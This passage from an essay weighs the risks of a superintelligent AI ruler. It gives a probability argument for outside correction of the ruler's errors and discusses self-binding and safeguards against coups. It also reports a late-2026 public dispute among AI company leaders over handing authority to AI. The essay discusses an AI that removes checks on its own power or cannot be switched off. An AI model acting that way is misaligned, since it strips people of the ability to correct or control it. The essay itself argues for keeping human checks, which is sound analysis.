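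Foreign countries also hold things that a ruler may destroy at home. If China did import sparrows from the Soviet Union, as the story goes, it could do so only because the Soviet Union had not joined its campaign to kill them. A world ruler that exterminated a species everywhere would have nowhere to get more. It could set aside grain stores, wildlife and regions with different policies, as Bostrom suggests a good singleton might, but nobody could make it.

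### Checks that a ruler keeps by choice

A wise ruler might want outsiders to be able to correct it. Suppose an AI with good aims has a 5 percent chance each decade of going wrong in a way it cannot notice, perhaps because of an error when it upgrades itself. Over a century, the chance of at least one such error is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

If outsiders could catch and reverse four out of five of these errors, the chance that at least one would go uncorrected would fall to about 10 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The outsiders would sometimes block good policies too, but a cautious ruler might accept that.

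People in power sometimes limit themselves. Davidson and colleagues mention that George Washington and most later American presidents chose not to seek a third term. They also cite the filibuster, a rule that lets a minority of senators block legislation, which the Senate has kept even though a simple majority could abolish it.

A superintelligent ruler would most need correcting after its aims had gone wrong, which is also when it would most want to remove the check on its power. American presidents kept to two terms by custom until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940. The United States later put the limit into its constitution, where a president could not simply ignore it. Mao invited criticism in January 1962 and decided later that year that his colleagues had gone too far.

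A ruler might try to bind itself permanently. Bostrom suggests that an agent could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. But his example is an agent that needs partners to trust it, and a ruler that needed nobody would have less reason to bind itself this way. People would also have to understand the AI well enough to verify the change.

It therefore seems safer to set up the checks before anyone has that much power, and to have other people control them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but not all of them without help. If people kept the power to overrule the AI, it would not be an unchecked authority.

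### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much power people should give to superintelligent AI. On 25 November the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems.

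According to Mills, supporters of this view think it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. They compare accepting to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

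Other executives rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, Newsweek, 2026) reports that he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will sideline humans. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, reports him saying that people shared this view because they thought the outcome inevitable, not because they thought it good.

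Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He argued that even if an autocracy could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting.

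Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but some tasks include governing decisions. For example, an official could easily have the same system forecast a harvest, which is a technical job, and set the grain quota, which also means deciding how much food peasants may keep.

The comparison with self-driving cars supports less than its proponents claim. A good safety record shows that the cars achieve an aim that almost everyone shares, and regulators can take them off the road if they stop achieving it. The record is little evidence of what an AI would do if people disagreed about the aim, or if nobody could switch it off.

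"Human control" is not enough either, because a dictator commanding obedient AI would also be a human in control. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, partly address this in *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November), which says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.
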